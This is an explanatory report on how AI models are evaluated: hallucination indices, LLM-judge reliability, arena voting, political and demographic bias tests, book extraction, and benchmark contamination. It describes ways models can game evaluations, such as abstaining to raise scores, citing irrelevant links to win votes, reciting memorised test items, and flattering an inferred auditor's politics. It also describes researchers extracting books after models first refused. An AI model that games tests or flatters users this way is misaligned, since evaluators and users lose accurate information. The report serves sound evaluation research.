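$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions} - \text{right}}$$

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, runs from −100 to 100. Here are two invented chatbots that each get 100 questions:

| Measure | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
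|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 10 | 50 |
| Index | 30 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 9% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 33% | 10% |

C knows more, but D has the higher index because it usually abstains when it doesn't know.

C's hallucination rate of 75% means that when C failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one three times out of four, even though only a third of its answers were false. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 100% despite an excellent index of 90.

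The index also depends on a judgment about how bad a wrong answer is. It subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If the penalty for a wrong answer were $w$ points instead of one, C would score $60 - 30w$ and D would score $45 - 5w$. C scores higher when $w$ is below 0.6, and a penalty that low might suit someone who checks every answer anyway. With a penalty of 3 points, C scores −30 and D scores 30.

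Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 models in November 2025. Only three models scored above zero at that time, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

The loophole is bigger in the company's overall Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of that index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. A model that answered no questions would earn the full 5%, the same credit as a model that got half the questions right and the other half wrong.

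Jackson and colleagues follow earlier work in attributing models' habit of guessing to other benchmarks, because a model gains nothing by abstaining on a test that counts only right answers. Reward models that give hedged answers low scores also encourage guessing.

### Results for current models

In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that had become too easy to separate models, so most scores fell although the models had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders:

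| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Claude Fable 5.2, Max: 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, Xhigh: 65 | Claude Fable 5.2, High: 64 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2, Max: 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, Xhigh: 78% | Claude Fable 5.2, High: 77% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Carbon, Medium: 4% | Gemini 4 Argon, High: 4% | LFM3-1.7B: 8% |

Fable's own hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two results. If 79 of 100 answers are right and the Net Score is 67, about 12 are wrong, and the other 9 are abstentions or partly right. Its hallucination rate is then 12 out of 21, or about 57% (rounding could move this by 6 points either way). Even the model with the best overall score, when it doesn't get a question right, gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining or being partly right.

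Gemini 4 Carbon at its Medium setting is much more cautious. Its Net Score can't be above Fable's third-place 64, so it got at most about 66% of the questions right. It got no more than 4 or 5 in 100 wrong. If its accuracy is near that 66% limit, deducting two points for each wrong answer instead of one would put it ahead of Fable.

Hallucination rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. LFM3-1.7B has a low rate, but with 1.7 billion parameters it can't store many obscure facts, so it presumably gets that rate by declining most of the questions.

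The best Net Score has risen from 4.8 to 67 in a year, even though the question set has become harder. But accuracy and caution have not always improved together. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reported that in April 2026, on the older questions, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. That works out to about 37 wrong answers from GPT-5.5 per 100 questions.

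Small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference. Each model answers the 3,000 questions once, and the choice of questions alone gives Fable's top score a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The margin is smaller for a difference between two settings because both get the same questions, but a one-point gap could still be due to chance.

The grader can change too. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader, citing agreement with human judgment. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, but the index averages several tests and could hide a larger change on this one.

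A bigger limitation is that many people use chatbots with web search, which the test excludes. Knowledge still matters with search, because a model has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a programmer's question about MCP. A model that reads this as "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" will search for the wrong thing. But a closed-book score doesn't measure how often a chatbot with web search will state something false.

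### Grading with and without a reference

The grader in AA-Omniscience only has to decide whether a short reply matches a reference, an easy task that models do very consistently. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview grade up to 200 answers that a small Llama model gave to TriviaQA questions. The judges saw the accepted answers. All three gave the same verdict 97.7% of the time, and Cohen's kappa between GPT-5-mini and Claude works out to about 0.96.

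These figures may leave out some hard cases, because the researchers counted only items that all three judges had graded, and Gemini's safety filters stopped it from grading nearly 30% of the items. The researchers also had five doctoral students label 100 answers, and the students' majority label matched GPT-5-mini's on 99. The exception was an off-topic answer containing the words "I don't know", which the students labeled wrong and GPT-5-mini labeled a refusal. On a test like AA-Omniscience, that difference would change the answer's score by a full point.

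Judges agree much less about long answers. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tested two small models they had trained to coach dental-hygiene students, one based on Qwen3-8B and the other on Granite-4.1-8B. Each coach wrote feedback on 200 invented cases. Five judges then marked whether each piece of feedback contained a hallucination, meaning an invented or unsupported claim or a patient detail that nobody had supplied. The judges had no reference answer for this question.

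| Judge | Flagged, Qwen-based coach | Flagged, Granite-based coach | Difference | Flags shared by at least one other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% | 17.5 points | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% | 3.0 points | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 3.5 points | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.0% | 11.5% | 2.5 points | 96% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 point | 81% |

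The measured hallucination rate depended far more on the judge than on the coach. On the same 200 answers from the Qwen-based coach, one judge flagged hallucinations nearly nine times as often as another. All five judges flagged that coach more often than its rival, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference was statistically significant. A developer who used that judge alone would conclude that the Qwen-based coach hallucinates almost twice as often as the other, while a developer who used any of the other four would find no clear difference.

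GPT-6.1 Sol raised 39 flags that none of the other four judges shared. It might have caught real errors that the others missed, or it might have flagged errors that don't exist. By contrast, Granite-4.2-30B passed 79 answers that at least two other judges had flagged. No dental hygienist has graded the answers, and without human labels nobody can tell which judge is most accurate or apply the usual correction for a judge's error rates.

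GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same hallucination verdict on 80.5% of the answers. Most answers got no flag from either model, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.47, half the value on TriviaQA.

The missing reference explains only part of this gap. Even when the same judges had a reference for scoring the coaches' correctness, the Granite-based coach's average ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 out of 1 depending on the judge. That reference was a whole piece of feedback written by Claude Sonnet 5, and experts had not checked it. Judges had to decide which differences from it mattered, a decision that hardly arises with a trivia question. High agreement on short factual answers is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge with medical advice, even when it has a reference answer.

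### When the labels are wrong

The human labels used to check which judge is right also contain errors. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Experts had compared each summary with the original article, and each collection labels its summaries as consistent or hallucinated. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the same summaries, explain their verdicts and quote the first unsupported phrase they found.

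Two human adjudicators reviewed cases where the two models and the original label didn't all agree. They reviewed all 41 such cases from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval. When the models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87%).

This is good evidence that the original labels contain mistakes, but the percentages probably overstate the models' accuracy. Two of the paper's authors adjudicated after reading the models' reasons and quoted phrases. They upheld 72 of the 78 hallucination flags that a model had raised against the original label or the other model, but only 28 of the 63 verdicts that a summary was sound. Pointing to a specific phrase makes an error easier to see, but it may also make a harmless phrase look like an error. When the adjudicators still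 disagreed after discussion, a majority vote that included both models decided the final label.

Strict rules for combining labels also explain some of the conflicts. A SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. A single 4 marks it as hallucinated, so a model that judges such a summary consistent hasn't necessarily missed an error.

Correcting the labels can change a comparison between judges. On QAGS-C, it raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%, so Gemini's lead grew from under 2 points to 6. The adjudicators never reviewed summaries where both models agreed with the original label, so any errors common to all three remain.

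Label errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 3 of every 100 reference answers in a factual test are wrong. A model that answers those three questions correctly is marked wrong on all three. If it has 30 recorded errors, 27 are real, so the label errors make little difference. If it has 12, as Claude Fable 5.2 does on AA-Omniscience, a quarter of its apparent hallucinations would come from wrong reference answers.

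### What votes can reveal about facts

Voters have no reference answers either, unless they look something up, so they can penalize an error only if they notice it.

Citations should help voters spot hallucinations, because they let voters check an answer's claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on 13 models with web search, on the Chatbot Arena site over seven weeks in spring 2025. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, as style control does, and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

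They then examined citations more closely in about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims, read the page cited for each claim and recorded whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had an effect of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. One more unit of either, on the study's scale, goes with a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

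These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations could have been better in other ways. The labels also came from a model. The simplest explanation is still that voters liked seeing citations and rarely opened them. If so, a model could climb this ranking by adding links unrelated to its claims.

Votes carry some information about factual accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but voters preferred the one with search when they had asked for a fact. In Search Arena, the version without search lost to rivals with search by 126 votes to 90. Requests for a single fact made up only 19% of Search Arena prompts, so an overall ranking mostly reflects other things.

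Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much an answer's accuracy affects votes. They used about 128,000 English-language battles from Arena, from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how accuracy, length, formatting and other features affected votes.

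Accuracy had the largest effect, but mainly when one answer was inaccurate. For an average user, an answer that scored 7 for accuracy beat an otherwise similar one that scored 3 in 73% of contests, while a perfect answer beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had a larger advantage, winning 60% of the time. A longer answer that scored 7 would therefore be estimated to beat a shorter perfect one narrowly, by about 52% to 48%. Votes can help identify a model that is often badly wrong, but they are a weak guide to which of two good models makes fewer mistakes.

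Users also differed in how much they valued accuracy. An estimated 16% gave judged accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Assuming instead that 10% of users mildly prefer them fits the data equally well. The researchers also treated every battle as independent, so some of the variation between users may come from one person caring about accuracy in one request and not in the next.

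GLM 5.2 scored accuracy without reference answers, so some of its scores may be wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample, the two models' scores fell in the same band (low, middle or high) for an estimated 81% of answers, but often differed on the middle band. Some voters who seem indifferent to accuracy may have judged it differently from GLM 5.2, and sometimes more correctly.

People's stated wishes somewhat support that reading. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI model should be like. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the responses. But some people wanted a source for every claim, others wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views. In estimates like Fradkin and colleagues', a voter who rejects an accurate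 answer because it cites no sources would appear to care little about accuracy.

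## What comparison shows about political and social bias

Testers have no reference answer, as they do for a date, for how far a response about the minimum wage should lean politically. Instead, they use paired-prompt tests, in which they send a model two requests that differ only in political side, or in the person described, and compare the answers for depth, tone and refusal.

In a hypothetical comparison, one prompt asks chatbot C for a short essay arguing that Congress should raise the minimum wage, and another asks for one arguing that it shouldn't. C answers the first with three paragraphs that cite two studies, and the second with four bullet points and a warning that many economists disagree. C didn't refuse either request, but the first essay has more depth and the second undercuts its own case.

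A single pair proves little, since C might have written the worse essay by chance. Suppose the tester runs 150 pairs and finds the two essays equally good in 115. If the left-wing essay is better in 30 of the other 35, C leans left. If those 35 split about evenly, C is merely inconsistent. Both results give an even-handedness score of 77%, so the tester also needs a figure that shows which side C favors, if any.

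This inconsistency can be large. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. The difference was not statistically significant. When they added rewording as a control to an earlier study of clinical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect of the patient's gender or the writing style. The same method did find a consistent gender bias in a task that matches biographies to occupations, so the control doesn't erase real effects.

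### Anthropic's test of six models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares six models from five companies on 1,350 pairs of prompts. The pairs covered 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and the tasks included persuasive essays, stories and jokes. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could find the first answer better, the second better, or both similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counted as even-handed if the judge gave the last of these a probability above 50%.

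| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Its own | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal. The judge also graded each answer for refusal and for acknowledging opposing views. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, at 46%.

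Anthropic has a conflict of interest. It sells two of the models, wrote the definition of even-handedness, trains Claude to meet it, and used Claude to grade competitors. Claude also ran with a system prompt requesting even-handed answers, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Two rivals scored slightly higher than Claude, so the results don't look like crude favouritism. Ordinary self-preference can't decide a verdict, because both answers in a pair come from the same model. A subtler risk is that the judge and the Claude models have learned the same idea of what a fair answer looks like.

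As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade answers to 250 of the prompts. The two judges agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. But because most pairs were even-handed, Cohen's kappa was only 0.55.

The judges differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely called the issue complex, or in which one side got a clearly better argument. Claude, as a judge, failed such pairs. Llama's 66% score therefore depends partly on how strictly the judge interprets "similarly helpful".

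### OpenAI's test of its own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different design, with about 500 prompts covering 100 topics and five versions per topic, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. In the charged liberal prompt on immigration, the user asks why the country funds "racist border militarization". In the charged conservative one, the user describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't at the border. People do write like this, but the two prompts aren't mirror images, so a difference between the answers may come from the questions rather than from political bias in the model.

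GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

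OpenAI tested only its own models, so these scores don't show how ChatGPT compares with its rivals. The post also doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

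### What readers notice

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge the slant of language models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations.

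On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

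Human ratings show whether people on each side think an answer is fair, which a developer writing a rubric can only guess. Readers can also notice what an answer leaves out. They saw one Alibaba model's answer as left-leaning because it supported abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that execution allows no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A judge using OpenAI's rubric could penalise the same omission as one-sided coverage, but only if it identified the missing arguments. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

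*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reused the study's questions in a *Washington Post* test of newer models. The models had to answer in at most 30 words, and a reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty words leave little room to argue both sides, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

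Claude's 43% here and its 95% in Anthropic's test come from different versions, but a single version could produce both results. It could write equally good essays for either side on request and still take a side when asked an open question.

### Gender, race and nationality

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on 407 matched questions about sex, race and religion. In one question, a founder asks for an email to two co-founders proposing how to split the company's shares. When the founder was male, Grok 4 proposed that he get 40% and final authority over key decisions. When the founder was female, it proposed equal shares of 33% and a role for her in team building and investor relations.

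A single difference between answers could be chance, so each model answered every version of a question three times, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, saw all the answers together. On a scale from 1 (no bias) to 5, the scores on questions about sex ran from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest scores on race and religion. All these scores are fairly low, given that the researchers chose questions that tend to provoke bias. Replacing explicit descriptions with typical first names cut the researchers' combined measure of bias by about 40%.

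Because GPT-5-mini is related to GPT-5, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 regrade the answers about sex. Most ratings changed little. In a separate check with 47 people, the judge's scores correlated well with human scores.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) measured its judge's error in more detail. Each pair of prompts described an invented violation of international law with the two countries swapped, so that Russia attacks Ukraine in one prompt and Ukraine attacks Russia in the other. For comparison, some pairs used fictional countries or real ones with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Seven open-weight models each answered 800 pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 judged each pair of answers in both orders and scored the difference in treatment from 0 to 15.

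All seven models treated pairs of countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the comparison pairs. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 4.96 on the contested pairs and 2.85 on the comparison pairs, where a higher score means less even treatment. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 4.53 and 3.75, so most of its score on contested pairs was ordinary inconsistency. Much of Qwen's score came from rejecting the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, which it did in 22.3% of contested pairs. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score on contested pairs, partly because it often refused both versions.

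Two people graded 50 of the pairs without seeing the scores from Claude, the judge. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.75 with each other and 0.50 with Claude. The researchers had picked half of these pairs for maximal disagreement. On the other half, picked at random, agreement was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 with Claude. A judge this accurate can compare averages over hundreds of pairs, but its score on one difficult pair is weak evidence.

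### When the judge has the same slant

A judge that shares a model's political slant may not detect it. Suppose people could agree on a political scale where 0 is the centre and positive numbers are to the left. Chatbot C's answers average +3 and chatbot D's average 0. A judge that places the centre at +3 will score C at 0 and D at −3. It measures the gap between them correctly, but makes C look neutral and D right-wing.

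Another judge with the same idea of the political centre would confirm the result. Judges could plausibly share one, because models learn from much of the same text and reward models inherit values from their base models. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried to avoid this by choosing three judges that had differed politically in their own tests: Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges agreed closely, with kappas from 0.84 to 0.91, but on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left) they gave a deliberately balanced answer an average of +15.5, with little spread between them.

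The rubric, rather than the judges' politics, may explain why the balanced answer scored as liberal. Its ten traits include moral certainty, which it appears to count as conservative, and nuanced pragmatism, which it appears to count as liberal, so a careful answer would gain liberal points. Seven of the eight models in the study scored between +25 and +39. If the balanced answer is at the true centre, those models are only 9 to 23 points to the left of it, and Grok is 23 points to the right instead of 8. This correction depends on a single answer, which could also lean left.

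When judges from different companies agree, their verdict is less likely to come from a random slip, a quirk of one model or one developer's favouritism. They may still share an error, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error produces no contradictions that would reveal it. In one of Li and colleagues' datasets, all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on the same 38 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, though some of the items may simply have been hard.

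Agreement with people is better evidence, and it varies with the task. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), GPT-4o and a human agreed 96.9% of the time on whether a model had refused, with a kappa of 0.93. Slant is harder to judge. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three judges had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings of political lean. All three human raters came from the researchers' own laboratory, so they could also share a slant. Surveying both Democrats and Republicans reduces that risk.

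Abboud and colleagues tested the judge more directly by masking the country names. Its scores for contested pairs fell by only 0.20 points more than its scores for fictional ones, so the judge's own bias for or against particular countries explains little of the result. Masking names can't hide which side a political essay takes, because the argument itself reveals it.

### Equal, neutral or accurate

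Even a perfect judge has to apply some standard, and the tests use different ones. Anthropic's test mainly measures whether a model gives both sides the same quality of help, so a model that flatters everyone could do well on it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican.

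The *Post*'s test comes closer to measuring neutrality, meaning that a model takes no side unless the user asks it to. But the choice of centre is political. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that moderate views are political positions too, so the spectrum has no neutral point. Presenting two sides also isn't always an improvement. One of the *Post*'s questions was whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and the test counted its answer as balanced.

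Accuracy can conflict with both of the other standards. If one prompt asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and its partner asks for evidence that they don't, equally persuasive answers would treat the users equally but misinform one of them. Readers' ratings can't settle such cases because, as Hall told Harrison, the answer people find neutral may not be the correct one. A tester can reasonably expect a model to present both sides on the death penalty, since people can agree about the facts and still weigh values differently. On a factual question, it makes more sense to grade accuracy first and then check whether the model corrects each side's errors equally firmly.

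## What comparison shows about memorisation

Memorisation is a model's retention of particular training text. Comparing answers to everyday prompts reveals little about it, because a chatbot could retain most of a novel and never quote it in ordinary use. Researchers instead give a model the start of a known text and compare its continuation with the original. Recovering training text this way is called extraction.

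The standard test uses a 100-token passage from the training data. The model receives the first 50 tokens, and extraction succeeds only if it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, long enough that an exact match is very unlikely without memorisation.

This test doesn't work well for checking whether a chatbot has memorised a whole book. Chatbots learn to reply to a message rather than continue it, so they often fail the test even on text they have memorised. Exact matching also becomes too strict as passages get longer. A model that picks the right next token 99% of the time would reproduce 50 tokens exactly in 61% of attempts, but 1,000 tokens in only 0.004%.

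Exact matching can miss memorised text even in short passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that a Llama 2 model had no measurable chance of producing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word, but an 86% chance of producing a version within five small edits.

### Extracting whole books

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four deployed models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the continuation was close enough, they kept asking for more. They supplied no other text from the book in their main runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first.

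The researchers measured success by near-verbatim recall:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{words in long matching passages}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

Software finds the long passages by first looking for runs of words that are the same in the book and the model's output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. If a model's version of an 80,000-word novel contains matching passages of 5,000, 2,900 and 100 words, plus forty scattered matches of 60 words each, only the three long passages count. Recall is then 8,000 / 80,000, or 10%. The measure also ignores passages that appear in the wrong order, so it tends to understate how much of the book the model reproduced.

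These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of the book, even though the researchers had mostly picked books that an earlier study found heavily memorised by another model, Llama 3.1 70B. Recall for an ordinary book would probably be lower still.

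Grok 3's near-verbatim recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but that is still about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1's recall for the same book was zero, although it wrote a scene with the same characters and much the same events. Near-verbatim recall doesn't measure that kind of imitation, which copyright law may cover.

As a control, the researchers tested the models on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the developers had collected the training data. None of the four models could continue it, which supports the view that the long matches came from memory. All four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a widely available training collection. They may have trained on it without memorising it, so a failed extraction doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data.

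Courts have considered this kind of evidence. In two US cases, judges found that training on books can be fair use, and noted that the authors who sued hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. A German court found that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy, and OpenAI appealed the ruling.

### Why the results are not a ranking

Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the four models by how much they memorise or how likely they are to reproduce memorised text. They tuned the settings separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, and they mostly report the best single run. For Gemini, they tried nine combinations of two settings on the *Harry Potter* book, found that recall varied widely, and kept the best result. As with private variants on Arena, the best of several attempts looks better than a typical one. A fair ranking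 would need many more books, repeated runs and the same conditions for every model.

The figures also depend on safeguards as well as memorisation. GPT-4.1 reproduced text from the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and then refused to go on, so its 4.0% partly reflects when it stopped. A second, more intensive set of runs recovered more text from GPT-4.1, which shows that the model had memorised passages the main runs didn't reach. A model with a low figure may therefore contain the text but refuse to reproduce it. A reliable refusal is valuable to a publisher worried about what users can get out of a chatbot, but it doesn't show a court whether the model contains a copy.

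These results are also more than a year old. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app by the end of November 2025, though the procedure still worked on some of the four systems on December 9. Newer models have different training data and safeguards, so they may give different figures.

### Test questions in the training data

Newer models have memorised some text, including parts of the tests that developers use to compare them. When a model's training data contains test questions or answers, which is called contamination, the model can score well by remembering answers instead of working them out.

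*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of contamination by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with and without benchmark problems in the data. A copy trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another copy, trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, contamination raised the score from 21.7% to 40.0%. The contaminated copy still got many problems wrong after training on each one three times, so a mediocre score doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated.

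Training data can be contaminated without containing an exact copy of the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, pieces of solutions and online discussions may remain after developers delete the original questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds that heavy practice on similar tasks can also raise a score. A model that has seen 10,000 school maths questions may answer a new one from a familiar pattern. Training on Arena prompts could help in a similar way.

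OpenAI found that models had memorised both test answers and related public information for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from public software projects. Its paper *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that all the leading models it tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version introduced it. The project's public release notes contained that information, so the model could have known it without having seen the test.

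The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make OpenAI's rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model, and it didn't use the results to rank the three models. It acknowledged that they probably differed in capability, which could affect how much of the test material each one reproduced.

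### When a model recites the test

The clearest evidence of contamination is a model writing out test questions that were not in its prompt. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for this in four base models, which have no conversational training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer.

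On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the test, including a spelling mistake in the original ("examble"). The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
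| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Marking every leaked item wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. But this correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. ERNIE's published figures suggest that it could have. On GSM8K, it correctly answered about 92% of the maths problems it had recited and about 86% of the others. On the science questions in OpenBookQA, it correctly answered about 97% of those it had not recited. It may have trained on the unrecited questions too, so the 86% and 97% could also be inflated. The corrected average is better read as a lower limit on ERNIE's ability than as an estimate of it.

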